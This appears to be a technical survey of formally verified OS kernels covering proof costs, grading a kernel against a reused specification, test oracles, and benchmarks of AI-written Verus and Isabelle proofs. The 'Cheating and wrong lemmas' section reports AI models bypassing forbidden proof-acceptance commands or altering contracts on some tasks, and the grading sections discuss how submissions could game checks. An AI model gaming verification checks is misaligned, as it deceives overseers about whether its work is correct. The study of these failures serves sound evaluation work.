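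The trusted parts need their own tests. A simple test could have exposed seL4's cache defect by mapping one page both with and without the cache, clearing the page, and comparing the two views. To test a verifier, the grader can submit programs with known errors and check that it rejects them. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools for testing the boundaries of verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. The tools would probably do less well on new bugs, because the researchers designed them after studying these 16.

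Tests of unverified code can miss errors that an author has deliberately hidden, such as a fault that appears only after a particular sequence of a million system calls. For short pieces such as the register-saving code, the grader can avoid this risk by supplying the code. Tests also can't rule out an undiscovered processor flaw like Meltdown, so the grade has to name the processor models it covers and be withdrawn if such a flaw is found.

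## What specifications and proofs cost

Verifying a kernel requires a specification, a proof and often new tools for the proof. Published figures tend to combine the effort spent on these, or to give lines of text instead of working time. The table gives the known figures for five systems. The seL4, Atmosphere and xv6 figures come from the people who verified those kernels. Those for CertiKOS and SeKVM, the verified hypervisor core, come from Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), which doesn't give working time.

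| System and tool | Lines of code | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (Isabelle) | 8,700 | 4,900 (abstract specification) | 165,000 | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools |
| CertiKOS (Rocq) | 6,500 | 1,400 (probably system calls and x86 model) | 95,000 | not given |
| SeKVM (Rocq) | 3,800 | 1,700 (contents not given) | 24,000 | not given |
| Atmosphere (Verus) | 6,000 | 14,300 (2,900 for system calls) | 5,800, including hints | 1.5 person-years |
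| xv6 (Rocq) | 6,657 | 85,030 (kernel functions) | 445,970 (kernel functions only) | two researchers, 102 days |

The figures in the specification column don't all cover the same things. The seL4 figure leaves out the 13,000 lines of Isabelle that describe the design. The CertiKOS figure probably includes a description of the hardware, because it matches the combined size of the system call specification and the x86 model. The Atmosphere figure also includes lines that don't describe system calls, presumably invariants and contracts for internal functions.

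Proof sizes also depend on how they are counted. Tao and colleagues give 34,200 lines for SeKVM's security proof, while Heiser gives 24,000. Atmosphere's published proof-to-code ratio of 3.32:1 includes specifications in the proof total. Without them, the ratio is about 1:1.

### The price of a specification

According to Klein et al. (2014), the abstract specification of seL4 took about 4 person-months. The design specification took another 3 person-months, spent setting up the translator from Haskell. Proving that the design refines the abstract specification took 8 person-years, and the proof about the C code took 3 person-years. Together, the two proofs took about 33 times as much effort as writing the abstract specification.

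This understates the work that went into the specification. The design came out of the Haskell prototype, which took a further 2 person-years, and the team kept correcting both specifications while working on the proof. Making the finished abstract specification precise enough for the confidentiality theorem, and repairing the existing proofs, later took 18.5 person-months, more than four times the effort of writing the specification originally.

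These figures are approximate. The team originally estimated 10 person-months for the integrity proof and 51 for confidentiality, but a later week-by-week count gave 7.4 and 40.7. The figures of 11 person-years for the correctness proof and 9 for its tools are still rough estimates.

Estimates in money vary even more. Klein et al. put the development and proof of seL4 at $362 per line of C, and expect $127 for a similar new kernel because the tools now exist. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gives about $700 per line, based on 25 person-years. Most of the difference comes from the assumed cost of labour, which works out at roughly $140,000 per person-year in the first estimate and $240,000 in the second. Both estimates are below the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international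 security standard. Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since certification mostly addresses security and includes work other than verification.

People write less proof and relatively more specification when they use an automated verifier. Chen and colleagues wrote two and a half times as many lines of specification as of proofs and hints, because Z3 finds much of the proof. They spent 1.5 person-years in total on the code, specification and proof of the verified parts.

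### Heiser's case against proof-to-code ratios

Researchers often compare verification projects by dividing lines of proof by lines of code. Heiser calls this ratio "a meaningless metric" because it ignores what the proof establishes. In his example, a weak specification for a function that sorts a list of integers might require only that the result has the right length and is in ascending order. A function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would meet it. Requiring every number in the result to come from the input still allows the list 1, 0, 1 to become 0, 0, 1. A complete specification must also say that each number occurs as often in the result as in the input. A stronger specification needs a longer proof for the same code, so proving more makes the ratio worse.

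The ratio of proof to code is also a poor guide to working time. Heiser's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) reports on BilbyFS, a file system written in a language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the translation is correct. For the two operations his group verified, 500 lines of code needed 7,500 lines of proof. This ratio of 15:1 is about a quarter lower than the roughly 20:1 he gives for seL4, but the effort per thousand lines of code was less than half as much, at 0.6 person-years compared with 1.4 for seL4.

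Heiser therefore compares proofs with specifications, but he doesn't expect a simple ratio there either. In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues found that proof size grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. They analysed 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and the two largest software verification projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a mechanism that could contribute to such growth. If a small lemma turns out to need extra machinery, the prover's user may have to add it to every theorem that depends on the lemma.

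With S for the size of the statement, P for the size of the proof and c for a constant, doubling the specification has this effect:

P = c·S²  ⇒  c·(2S)² = 4P

If the rule applied to seL4 as a whole, doubling the specification from 4,900 to 9,800 lines would quadruple the proof from 165,000 to 660,000 lines. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites a study of seL4 in which effort grew in proportion to proof size. On that basis, the proof would take 44 person-years instead of 11, while writing the specification might take 8 months instead of 4.

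Dividing the system into independent modules would reduce the effort. Two modules with specifications the size of seL4's would need 22 person-years, or about 27 if each specification had to be 10% longer to describe the interface between them. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) uses this argument to justify the small, separate modules of LionsOS. Heiser doubts that dividing seL4 itself could save much effort, because almost everything in the kernel is connected.

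The quadratic rule comes from lemmas in Isabelle, so applying it to whole kernels is an extrapolation. In Heiser's figures, the ratio of proof size to the square of specification size is seven times as high for CertiKOS as for seL4. Changes to seL4 don't fit the rule well either. When the team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, the Haskell code grew by 37% and re-verification took 32% of the effort already spent. If the specification grew at the same rate as the code, the rule would predict 88%. The rule is a good reason to expect large specifications to need disproportionately more proof effort, but it can't predict the budget of a particular project.

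### How far automation can go

Chen and colleagues argue that automated tools have made kernel verification practical, even for a kernel full of pointers. Verifying their kernel, Atmosphere, takes less than 20 seconds on a laptop, which is faster than compiling the kernel, so a programmer can check each change immediately. They also report that testing took much less effort.

Heiser, writing six months before the Atmosphere paper appeared, accepts that automated proofs take less effort when they work. A rough reading of his graph suggests a factor of five, though he doesn't claim it is a reliable prediction. He objects that automated tools can handle only fairly simple specifications, and he doesn't expect them to verify anything as complex as seL4 soon. He also says that every supposedly similar but simpler kernel he has seen gives up some generality or performance.

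The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which kernels are comparable. Atmosphere lacks some of seL4's flexibility in managing resources, but it runs on several cores and the seL4 proof covers only one. Verifying Atmosphere took about a seventh of the effort of verifying seL4. If the quadratic rule held across the two kernels, Atmosphere's shorter system call specification would account for a factor of 2.9, leaving a factor of about 2.5 for the tools, the simpler design and everything else. This estimate is crude because a line of Verus and a line of Isabelle can express different amounts. Atmosphere is good evidence that a small team can verify a useful microkernel with automated tools, but it doesn't show that the same tools could have verified seL4.

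### Changing and porting a verified kernel

Any change to a verified kernel can break existing proofs. The seL4 team's experience with such changes has varied widely. All times in the table are for one person.

| Change to seL4 | Implementation | Re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing calls | 1 day | under 1 week |
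| Fast path for common messages | not given | 5 months |
| Single-use reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5–2 years |

The proof work a change requires depends more on how many invariants it affects than on its size. Reply capabilities took a lot of proof work because they let operations that the team had carefully restricted occur on many new paths. Some conditions those operations relied on were false on those paths, and the team had to re-prove the altered invariants for the whole kernel.

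Invariants can also save work. In one case, they let the team cut an optimisation from about 20 lines to one. Verified code also needs no fixes for implementation bugs, which are a common kind of maintenance. But the work of re-verifying code delays improvements. In 2014, the best unverified version of seL4's message path took 188 processor cycles, compared with 227 for the verified version, according to Klein et al. New features and theorems also leave more proof to maintain. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives 200,000 lines for the original proof and around 500,000 for all seL4 proof files in 2015.

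Klein et al. give no figure for porting the proof to a new processor. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm were finished only in 2026, which suggests that porting remains slow. Much of the reasoning about C can carry over, but page tables and other hardware-specific code need new proofs.

A port of xv6 would probably affect far more of its proof, because the theorem is about RISC-V machine code. The function proofs depend on about 105,000 lines of rules for RISC-V instructions. So far, Kaashoek and Zeldovich have adapted the proof only to new versions of the kernel and the RISC-V model. Their 26 kernel updates changed 118,420 lines of agent-written specification and proof. The 25 updates with surviving records took 39.5 hours of agent time and 157 prompts in total, mostly for mechanical changes. One update to the RISC-V model took 10.9 hours because it required revising the page-table proofs.

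### Converos as a cheaper alternative

A team that lacks the resources for a full proof can specify only the parts where bugs are most likely. *Converos* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Asterinas, a Linux-compatible kernel written in Rust. It specifies 12 concurrency modules, including locks, in PlusCal, a language for describing algorithms. A model checker then searches the possible interleavings for deadlocks and other errors, and a conformance check looks for differences between each specification and the Rust code.

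The work uncovered 20 bugs, including data races, deadlocks and kernel panics. It took four person-months, the same as writing seL4's abstract specification alone. The specifications were 0.3 to 2.3 times as long as the code. A developer can start with a coarse specification and add detail where necessary.

The result is weaker than a proof because a model checker typically explores a limited configuration, such as a few threads competing for one lock, and a conformance check can miss differences that its runs don't reach. Converos is therefore strong evidence that partial specifications expose bugs with little effort, but it can't establish that the modules are free of bugs.

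### What changes when agents write the proof

The xv6 project has 240 lines of Rocq for every line of kernel code, about 12 times seL4's ratio. Even if its two researchers worked on it full-time, they spent less than 0.6 person-years, about a twentieth of the effort on the seL4 proof. The theorems differ, so the two projects' productivity can't be compared directly, but lines of proof are clearly no longer a measure of human labour.

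The ratio depends on what is counted. Leaving out generated files reduces it from 240 to 190, and counting only the proofs of kernel functions reduces it to 67. The agents also wrote long, specialised proofs instead of using Rocq's general automation, because the longer proofs were faster to check. An agent later translated the project into Lean, and that version was about half as long and took about a fifth of the time to check.

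Computing is now a larger part of the cost. The agents ran for 2,153 hours, including time spent waiting for Rocq. They produced 235 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and read 174 billion. Nearly all of the text they read was repeated and cached. The researchers paid subscription fees, which may not reflect what this computing cost to provide.

Slow proof checking limits how many attempts an agent can make. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that a single step in seL4's C proof can take more than a minute. At one minute each, a thousand failed attempts in sequence would take about 17 hours.

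Designing the specification still requires human work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed about 160,000 words of prompts, roughly three times the length of their paper. They found that changing existing specifications took longer than any other part of proof development, because each change could affect many other files. Agents could write new specifications and proofs with little supervision but needed careful instructions to revise old ones.

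Specifications were easier to improve because proof attempts took little effort. When the researchers were unsure about a draft, they asked an agent to prove it even though they expected the attempt to fail. The agent would complete most of the proof and get stuck on the difficult cases, which showed the researchers what to correct.

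## Using an existing kernel specification to grade a new kernel

People still have to design a kernel's specification even when agents write the proofs, so reusing one specification for many kernels would save work. If a person or an AI system submits a new kernel that should offer the same system calls as an existing one, the grader could require a proof that the new code meets the existing kernel's specification, and let a program check the proof. No project described so far has graded an independently written kernel this way, but some have done parts of it.

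### The procedure

Before any code arrives, the grader fixes the specification, the machine model, the tools and the axioms that a proof may use. The grader also defines a function, obs, for what programs and devices can observe in a state. The submitter supplies the compiled kernel, an abstraction relation R, an invariant I and a proof. With c₀ for any state in which the kernel can finish booting, the proof has to establish all of the following:

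I(c₀) ∧ ∃ a₀. Init(a₀) ∧ R(a₀, c₀)
I(c) ∧ R(a, c) ∧ Code(c, c′)  ⇒  I(c′) ∧ ∃ a′. Spec(a, a′) ∧ R(a′, c′)
I(c) ∧ R(a, c)  ⇒  obs(a) = obs(c)
every system call returns

In *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019) ask developers for similar inputs: the specification's state, a functional specification, an abstraction function and an invariant. Developers who check their own kernel can write all four, but for grading, the grader must supply the first two.

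A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because a correct kernel also fails if its author can't finish the proof. An SMT-based verifier can help by producing a counterexample. Nelson and colleagues found that specifications with quantifiers could overwhelm the solver, so they temporarily lowered limits such as the maximum number of pages while debugging.

### Specifications that reject good kernels or accept bad ones

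A specification may describe its first implementation too closely. Nelson and colleagues demonstrate their method on a short program that replaces the number in register a0 with its sign. The program keeps an intermediate result in register a1, and their detailed specification fixes both registers:

a0′ = sign(a0);  a1′ = 1 if a0 < 0, otherwise 0

A program that computed the same sign but cleared a1 before returning would fail the specification for every negative number. Nelson and colleagues point out that the specification could instead let a1 take any value. Someone grading a kernel should likewise remove from its specification every detail that no program can observe. Verifying a second kernel with a different internal design would show whether any such details remain.

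The submitter might also choose an R that makes the claim empty. If R relates no states, any code satisfies the condition on single steps, but the condition on c₀ fails. If R relates every abstract state to every concrete one, the submitter can match each step of the code with any step the specification allows. The condition on obs rules this out, provided obs includes return values and the memory that programs can reach. A stronger safeguard is a final theorem that doesn't mention R, like Jitterbug's theorem about compiled eBPF programs.

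In the seL4 proofs, Proofcraft's *Abstract datatype for the executable specification* bases the observable state of the design specification on the abstract state. The function that translates the design state into the abstract state therefore affects what the theorem claims, and a grader who reused this arrangement would have to write or review that function.

Preconditions that no call can meet also make a contract worthless. Atmosphere's contract for mmap assumes that all the kernel's invariants hold before the call. If a submitter's invariants contradicted one another, every such contract would be true, and again only the condition on c₀ would fail. A submitter could also add a precondition about the arguments, for example that v is a valid address. The grader has to forbid this because a program can put any value in a register. Serval's verifiers therefore start each system call with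 arbitrary values in the general-purpose registers.

The grader's own specification can contain an impossible precondition too. If the rule for map required page g to be both free and already mapped, no call to map could succeed, and a kernel that always returned an error would satisfy the specification for map. To catch this, the grader can prove that each call succeeds in at least one reachable state.

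Finally, a specification may allow failure too freely. Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Android Shell*, specify Google's pKVM hypervisor and let many calls report that memory has run out, whether or not it has. seL4's abstract scheduler similarly allows the kernel to idle forever. The grader can tie failure to a condition, for example:

map may return "out of memory" only if it needs a new page-table node and no page is available for one

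The specifications of memory calls will be nondeterministic unless the abstract state accounts for all memory. Chen and colleagues designed Atmosphere to account for all memory partly for this reason. If a specification has to leave open whether these calls succeed, the grader can also run programs that need them to succeed. Even the seL4 project tests its verified code, to confirm that the interface is what the developers intended.

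### Four submissions for the map example

The map call from the worked example only adds mappings, so the effect of a missing TLB flush is clearer with a call that removes one. For unmap(p, v), the precondition is that M(p, v) = g for some page g. The effect is:

M′(p, v) is undefined;  Free′ = Free ∪ {g};  the call returns 0

As with map, everything else stays the same, and a failed precondition gives an error without changing the state. The specification also covers programs. If process p writes to an address v where M(p, v) is undefined, the processor must raise a page fault.

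Suppose the machine has one core, process 1 has page 7 at address 12,288, and pages 8 and 9 are free. There are four kernels to grade, each with at most one fault.

| Submission | Behaviour | What decides the grade | Grade if the grader omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct kernel | follows both rules | every condition holds | accepted |
| Second mapping changed | map(1, 8192, 8) also replaces page 7 at 12,288 with page 8 | frame condition: M′(q, w) = M(q, w) for every other entry | accepted |
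| Always an error | map returns an error and changes nothing | success clause: map returns 0 when its precondition holds | accepted |
| No TLB flush | unmap clears the page-table entry but leaves the old translation in the TLB | a TLB in the machine model, with the page-fault rule | accepted |

The changed mapping satisfies the invariants from the worked example because page 8 still belongs to only one process and is no longer free. Page 7 is now neither free nor mapped, so a rule against losing pages would also expose the fault. The kernel that always returns an error satisfies every invariant too.

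The missing flush causes trouble only after several steps:

1. Process 1 maps page 8 at address 8,192 and writes to it, and the processor caches the translation.
2. Process 1 calls unmap(1, 8192). The kernel clears the entry and marks page 8 as free.
3. Process 1 calls map(2, 4096, 8), which gives page 8 to process 2.
4. Process 1 writes to 8,192 again. The processor uses the cached translation and changes process 2's memory.

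The specification requires a page fault at step 4. In a machine model without a TLB, the processor reads the empty page-table entry and raises the fault, so the buggy kernel passes. According to the overview of its machine interface, seL4 assumes that some hardware functions don't change state the C code can observe. If the flush is one of them, deleting the call to it changes nothing in the model. The xv6 machine model includes a TLB, although it may discard a translation that a real processor would keep.

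### How closely three specifications follow their kernels

seL4's abstract specification leaves some internal choices open. For example, a new kernel could store the record of derived capabilities in any structure that represents the specified tree. But the specification fixes the interface in detail. The types in General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Basic Data Structures* (2014) are supposed to be independent of the processor, yet the file imports object sizes and the widths of several bit fields from processor-specific files. An older version of *Basic Data Structures* lists the objects that a program can ask for, such as threads, message endpoints and capability tables. It identifies the place of a capability by the object that contains it and an index. A kernel without capability tables couldn't meet this specification without imitating them.

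Hyperkernel's specification hides the layout of the C structures, but its interface follows the hardware. Each of the four levels of the page table has its own system call, so a kernel for a processor with three-level page tables would need a modified specification. The specification is also a function, so it allows a new kernel only one next state for a given state and system call.

Atmosphere's specification is the hardest of the three to separate from its code. The rule for mmap published by Chen and colleagues represents the states before and after the call with the type `Kernel`, which the executable code also uses. The page-table structure, for example, contains both the hardware register value for the real table and the proof-only map. The rule also identifies threads by pointers. One clause requires the kernel's record of every thread to stay the same, so a new kernel that counted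 system calls in those records would apparently violate it, even though no program could see the count. To reuse the rule, a grader would have to define a separate abstract type and require a translation from the new kernel's data to that type.

### One seL4 specification for several processors

seL4 already uses one specification for kernels on different hardware. The seL4 directory for the abstract specification has a subdirectory for each of five architecture variants alongside the shared files. Brecknell and Beeren (2021), in *Architecture Split*, explain that the aim is to find abstractions of hardware details that allow lemmas to hold for every processor. A change from July 2025 shows how this works. Klein added a new kind of capability for the three Arm variants. He also added a general interface to the shared rules for deriving capabilities, with default definitions for RISC-V and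 x86.

This case shows that a specification can treat the processor as a parameter. However, the same project maintains the specification and all the kernels and can change them together, whereas a grader can't adjust the specification whenever a submission doesn't fit.

A less detailed specification could accept a wider range of kernels. The seL4 project has one that covers only the protection state and represents even page tables as capabilities, and a proof connects it to the abstract specification. seL4's *Static Separation Kernel API* removes every system call except notifications, and a proof shows that an appropriately configured seL4 is equivalent to this smaller kernel. A new kernel for fixed partitions could aim to meet the smaller specification without copying the rest of seL4.

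### Serval and its ports of CertiKOS and Komodo

The closest case to grading a new kernel is the work on Serval, in which the researchers took two verified systems and proved new versions with a different tool. To build a verifier with Serval, a developer writes an interpreter for the processor's instructions. The framework then runs it symbolically, as Hyperkernel's verifier does with LLVM code. If a0 contains the symbol X, the sign program ends with this value in a0:

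−1 if X < 0;  1 if X > 0;  0 otherwise

An SMT solver compares this result with the specification for every possible X. Branches make the analysis harder because the address of the next instruction may itself become a formula, such as "4 if X < 0, otherwise 2", and a simple interpreter would then consider every instruction in the program. Serval splits such a formula into its possible addresses and follows each separately. Without this and similar optimisations, the refinement proofs for the two ported systems did not finish within two hours.

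Nelson and colleagues ported the single-core version of CertiKOS from x86 to RISC-V. They also ported Komodo, which protects enclaves from the operating system, from Arm to RISC-V. Their verifier checks the compiled binary, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted and a grader could accept a binary from any compiler. The verifier decodes the instructions with a standard tool, then encodes them again and compares the result with the original bytes, so that tool doesn't have to be trusted either.

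| | CertiKOS port | Komodo port |
|---|---|---|
| Code, lines | 1,988 | 2,310 |
| Abstraction function and invariant, lines | 438 | 439 |
| Functional specification, lines | 124 | 445 |
| Safety properties, lines | 297 | 578 |
| Refinement check, seconds | 92–138 | 275–309 |
| Check of safety properties, seconds | 33 | 477 |

Each port took about four person-weeks, partly because the team could reuse the original designs, code and specifications. But they also changed the specifications. As in NiKOS, spawn no longer loads a program file, and an unprivileged library does the loading instead. This corrects the mismatch over memory in the CertiKOS specification, which the original proof missed because it assumed the loader was correct instead of verifying it.

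They also changed how spawn numbers processes. If every process may have N children, the original gives the next child of process p this number:

N·p + (children so far) + 1

With N = 4, the children of process 1 are numbered from 5 to 8, so the number 7 shows a child that its parent already had two others. The original noninterference theorem allows a parent to reveal information to its child in this way. In the new version, the parent chooses any number from its range.

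The Komodo port needed an extra call because RISC-V's page tables have three levels, while the original Arm version used two. To map a page, callers now pass a page-table node and an index instead of a virtual address, which simplifies the kernel's work.

The noninterference theorems had to change as well. The originals compare states after action sequences of any length, which Serval can't express. For CertiKOS, Nelson and colleagues proved three properties of single actions that the original developers had used in their proof. For both systems, they also proved the conditions from Nickel. In Komodo's case, the new condition forbids a call that overwrites an enclave's memory with zeros, which the original would permit. Nelson and colleagues note that the original may also catch bugs that the new one misses, so a kernel that satisfies one condition may not satisfy the other.

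The ports show that much of a specification can be reused with a new processor, a new tool and partly new code. But a strict grader using the original interfaces would have rejected both ports, so they don't show that an unchanged specification can grade a new kernel.

A mismatch with the specification isn't always a fault in the code. Nelson and colleagues wrote a specification for Keystone, another system for enclaves, and compared it with the implementation by hand. They found a weakness that let an enclave create further enclaves, and a page-table check that isolation did not require. The developers accepted their suggestions on both. A grader who treated every difference as an error would have marked the code down for a harmless check.

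### The pKVM specification as a test oracle

When nobody can supply a proof, the grader can still use the specification as a test oracle, to check whether the result of each test is correct. Memarian and colleagues did this for pKVM, the hypervisor that isolates Android's Linux kernel and virtual machines from one another. They wrote the specification in C and compiled it into the hypervisor.

One call lets Linux, the host, share a page of its memory with pKVM. The test proceeds like this:

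1. When the call begins, the added code records the processor's registers.
2. When pKVM locks a page table, the added code reads the table and records it as a map from addresses to pages.
3. Before pKVM releases the lock, the added code records the map again.
4. When the call ends, a specification function calculates the expected result from the first recording alone. If the host doesn't have exclusive ownership of the page, the result is a permission error. Otherwise the page appears in the maps of both the host and pKVM.
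5. The added code compares the expected and recorded states.

For each recorded part k of the state, the comparison is:

recorded(k) = expected(k), if the specification function calculates k;  recorded(k) = before(k), otherwise

The second case works as a frame condition at run time, so the comparison would catch a kernel that changed a second mapping if a test triggered the fault. It would not detect a missing TLB flush, because the recorded maps come from the page tables in memory.

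The team wrote 41 tests by hand, as well as a random tester that made about 200,000 calls per hour. Completely random calls would soon crash Linux, for example by giving away memory that Linux was using, so the tester used a simple model of page ownership to avoid most such calls.

The project found five bugs in pKVM, but only one by running the specification. That bug could make pKVM panic if the host changed its mappings while pKVM was handling a page fault. The researchers found the other four while reading the code to write the specification. Random testing also exposed nine errors in the specification. pKVM was already fairly mature, so testing against the specification might find more bugs in new code. The team also planted a few bugs, and the tests found them.

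The whole effort took about one person-year, compared with roughly 30 for developing pKVM. The handwritten tests ran 11.5 times slower with the checks, which is acceptable for testing but not for use on phones. The oracle also depends on pKVM's internal design, so when the developers added a lock for each virtual processor, the researchers had to divide the recorded state in the same way.

A test oracle can't show that the code is correct in states that the tests never reach. This one also omits side channels, device access and the interrupt controller, and doesn't check that every call eventually returns. Its rule for memory errors takes the return code from the implementation, so a hypervisor that always reported that it was out of memory would pass the comparison for many calls. Rejecting it would take tests that require a successful result.

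A grader who reused the oracle for another hypervisor would need new code to record that hypervisor's state. The submitter shouldn't write this code, because the code could then just report the expected state, much like a badly chosen R. For page tables, the grader can write it from the processor's documented format. The oracle also runs with the same privileges as the code it checks. Memarian and colleagues consider it quite unlikely that a bug in pKVM would corrupt the recorded state in a way that kept the bug from being detected. That is reasonable for accidental bugs, but a submission optimised to pass could overwrite the record. The grader would therefore be safer running the comparison outside the kernel, for example in an emulator.

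## How well AI systems write kernel code, specifications and proofs

When a grader requires a proof, an AI system has to write both the kernel code and a proof that the code meets the grader's specification. If no suitable specification exists, someone has to write one. Most studies test one of these tasks and hold the others fixed, so a high score for proofs is weak evidence of how well AI systems write code or specifications. The evidence is best for proofs, because a proof checker can grade them automatically.

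### Proofs about existing Rust code

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, took 849 functions and lemmas from eight projects that people had already verified with Verus. They include 157 from Atmosphere and 204 from NRKernel, a verified page table. The researchers removed the proofs and asked AI systems to write new ones. A simplified function from NRKernel shows the kind of reasoning involved. It takes a number of address bits w and returns the highest physical address:

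requires 32 ≤ w ≤ 52;  returns 2ʷ − 1;  ensures result < 2⁵²

The code calculates 2ʷ by shifting a 1 left, so the human proof gives two facts to a solver for bit operations: 2ʷ is greater than 1, which keeps the subtraction from going below zero, and 2ʷ is at most 2⁵². Most of the 849 tasks are much larger. On average, they contain 498 lines of specification, and the human proofs add 54 lines.

Each task is a single file with all the definitions the proof needs. The AI system works as a coding agent and can run Verus any number of times. It may not change the code or the contracts, or use commands that make Verus accept a statement without proof, and a separate program checks for both. A pass therefore means that Verus accepts a proof that the original function meets its original contract, assuming that the other functions in the file meet theirs.

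| Model | All 849 tasks | 157 Atmosphere tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 17% | 9% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50% | 43% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 64% | 62% | $6.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 81% | 83% | $5.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 94% | 93% | $13.65 |

The table gives results for general-purpose coding agents. Yang and colleagues also built their own agent, which chooses among specialised strategies such as induction or case analysis. It raised o4-mini's score from 17% to 41% but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. Sonnet 4.5 probably did worse because the agent made it fix errors in small steps. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

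Seven of the eight projects were already public, so the models could have seen the human proofs in training. Yang and colleagues received the code for the eighth, Atmosphere, privately in late November 2025, and both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did about as well on it as on the whole benchmark. The lines Sonnet 4.5 wrote for a task also had a median overlap of only 6.5% with the human proof. These results are good evidence that the models were constructing proofs rather than recalling them.

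However, 460 of the tasks reveal part of the answer. The human proof uses helper lemmas, and the file states them without their proofs, so the model can see how an expert divided up the problem. When Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%. The average cost with Opus 4.5 was $52 per task. On the hardest project, a controller for the server-management system Kubernetes, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks without lemmas.

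Many proofs about that controller need a stronger invariant than the one in the task, as the proof for the map call did in the worked example. Inventing such invariants is a large part of verifying a new kernel, so the results without lemmas are a better guide to how well AI systems would do that work.

Success rates per function also make a kernel look closer to finished than it is. Opus 4.5 left about 11 of the 157 Atmosphere tasks unproved, and no combination of model and agent proved eight of those. A grader that requires a complete proof would reject the kernel because of these functions. Still, the remaining work would be small. Running Opus 4.5 on all the Atmosphere tasks cost about $2,450 and took roughly 48 hours of agent time. Chen and colleagues spent 1.5 person-years on Atmosphere, but that also covered the design, code and specification, which the model was given.

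### Cheating and wrong lemmas

Some models broke the rules when they couldn't find a proof. Without access to the program that checks for illegal changes, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%, although their instructions forbade it. When the models could run the checker, the rates fell below 1.5%. The same program detects the remaining cases, so a grader can reject them automatically.

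A failed proof can also reveal that the statement is false. Atmosphere's developers had left ten lemmas in one file unproved, and Yang and colleagues gave that file to Sonnet 4.5. One lemma claimed that after removing the first element of a non-empty list, the rest of the list does not contain that element. After several failed attempts, the model found a counterexample:

s = [1, 1];  the rest of s is [1], which contains 1

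The model proposed adding the condition that the list has no duplicates. It suggested changes to five lemmas in total, and human experts confirmed all five. It finished the file in 12 minutes at a cost of $11.

Sonnet 4.5 also completed 23 of 25 other unfinished proofs in Atmosphere. For 17 of the 25, people had already written much of the proof. The model finished 16 of these when given the human work, but only 6 when it started from scratch. This suggests that models can be much more effective when they build on a person's partial proof than when they work alone.

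### KVerus and the Asterinas memory manager

A benchmark that puts every relevant definition in one file does not test whether an AI system can find those definitions, which proof engineers normally have to do. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written proofs in CortenMM, the memory manager of the Asterinas kernel, where the definitions are spread over many files. The system collects the definitions that a proof depends on, up to three references away. It also searches for useful lemmas by meaning. Many of the project's lemmas have no comments, so a language model first writes a short description of each. The model then writes a proof, and the system sends Verus's error messages back to the model for repair.

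KVerus proved 23 previously unverified functions and lemmas in CortenMM. The Asterinas developers reviewed the proofs and accepted them into the project, where they make up 21% of the module's proof code. This is stronger evidence of practical value than a benchmark score, because the developers have to maintain the proofs they accept. But only two of the 23 proofs concern code that runs. Nine establish mathematical facts about the page-table tree, and twelve concern the abstract state machines that describe how processors lock parts of it.

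Liu and colleagues also removed existing proofs from CortenMM to create 166 benchmark tasks. KVerus solved 52 of them with Claude Sonnet 4, counting a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The same model solved five when given Verus's error messages but no extra project information. Without the lemma search, KVerus solved seven, so finding the right lemma was a large part of the difficulty.

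The 31% score is not directly comparable with the 94% in VeruSAGE-Bench because the tasks and models differ. Both studies include the same memory allocator, with 89 tasks in each, which allows a closer comparison. Sonnet 4 solved 56% of these tasks as part of KVerus and 75% as a general coding agent with all the definitions in one file. This suggests that how researchers present a task can matter as much as using a new model, but the agents worked under different limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching a project.

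As in Atmosphere, some failures came from wrong specifications. KVerus proved 10 of 15 steps in one of CortenMM's state machines, and Liu and colleagues inspected the other five and found specification problems. In one of those five, a processor locking a range of addresses skips a branch of the page-table tree because it is empty. The specification did not require the branch to be inside the range or to be different from the range's root. A human expert added both conditions.

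Correct proofs sometimes needed editing too. KVerus wrote more than 100 lines to show that the initial state satisfies seven invariants, and an expert later did it in 34. Verus accepts either version, but the developers have to update their proofs whenever Verus changes, which happened eight times in six months.

### Theorems from the seL4 proofs

seL4 offers a larger supply of test material, with tens of thousands of theorems in Isabelle. In these studies, the model receives a theorem and has to write a proof script that Isabelle accepts. The theorem's statement and the library of earlier lemmas are fixed. Early results were poor: GPT-4 proved about 27% of 340 selected theorems, and a smaller model trained on seL4 proofs managed less than 10% of a broader set.

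The system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proves 77.6% of its test theorems. It uses Mistral-7B, a model small enough to run on local hardware, after further training on 26,081 other seL4 theorems. The system searches for a proof step by step:

1. The model proposes up to 128 next steps for the current goal.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If a step fails, the system substitutes a similar lemma name or another proof command.
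3. Two of Isabelle's tools look for counterexamples to the new goals, and the system discards any goal that is false or that it has already seen.
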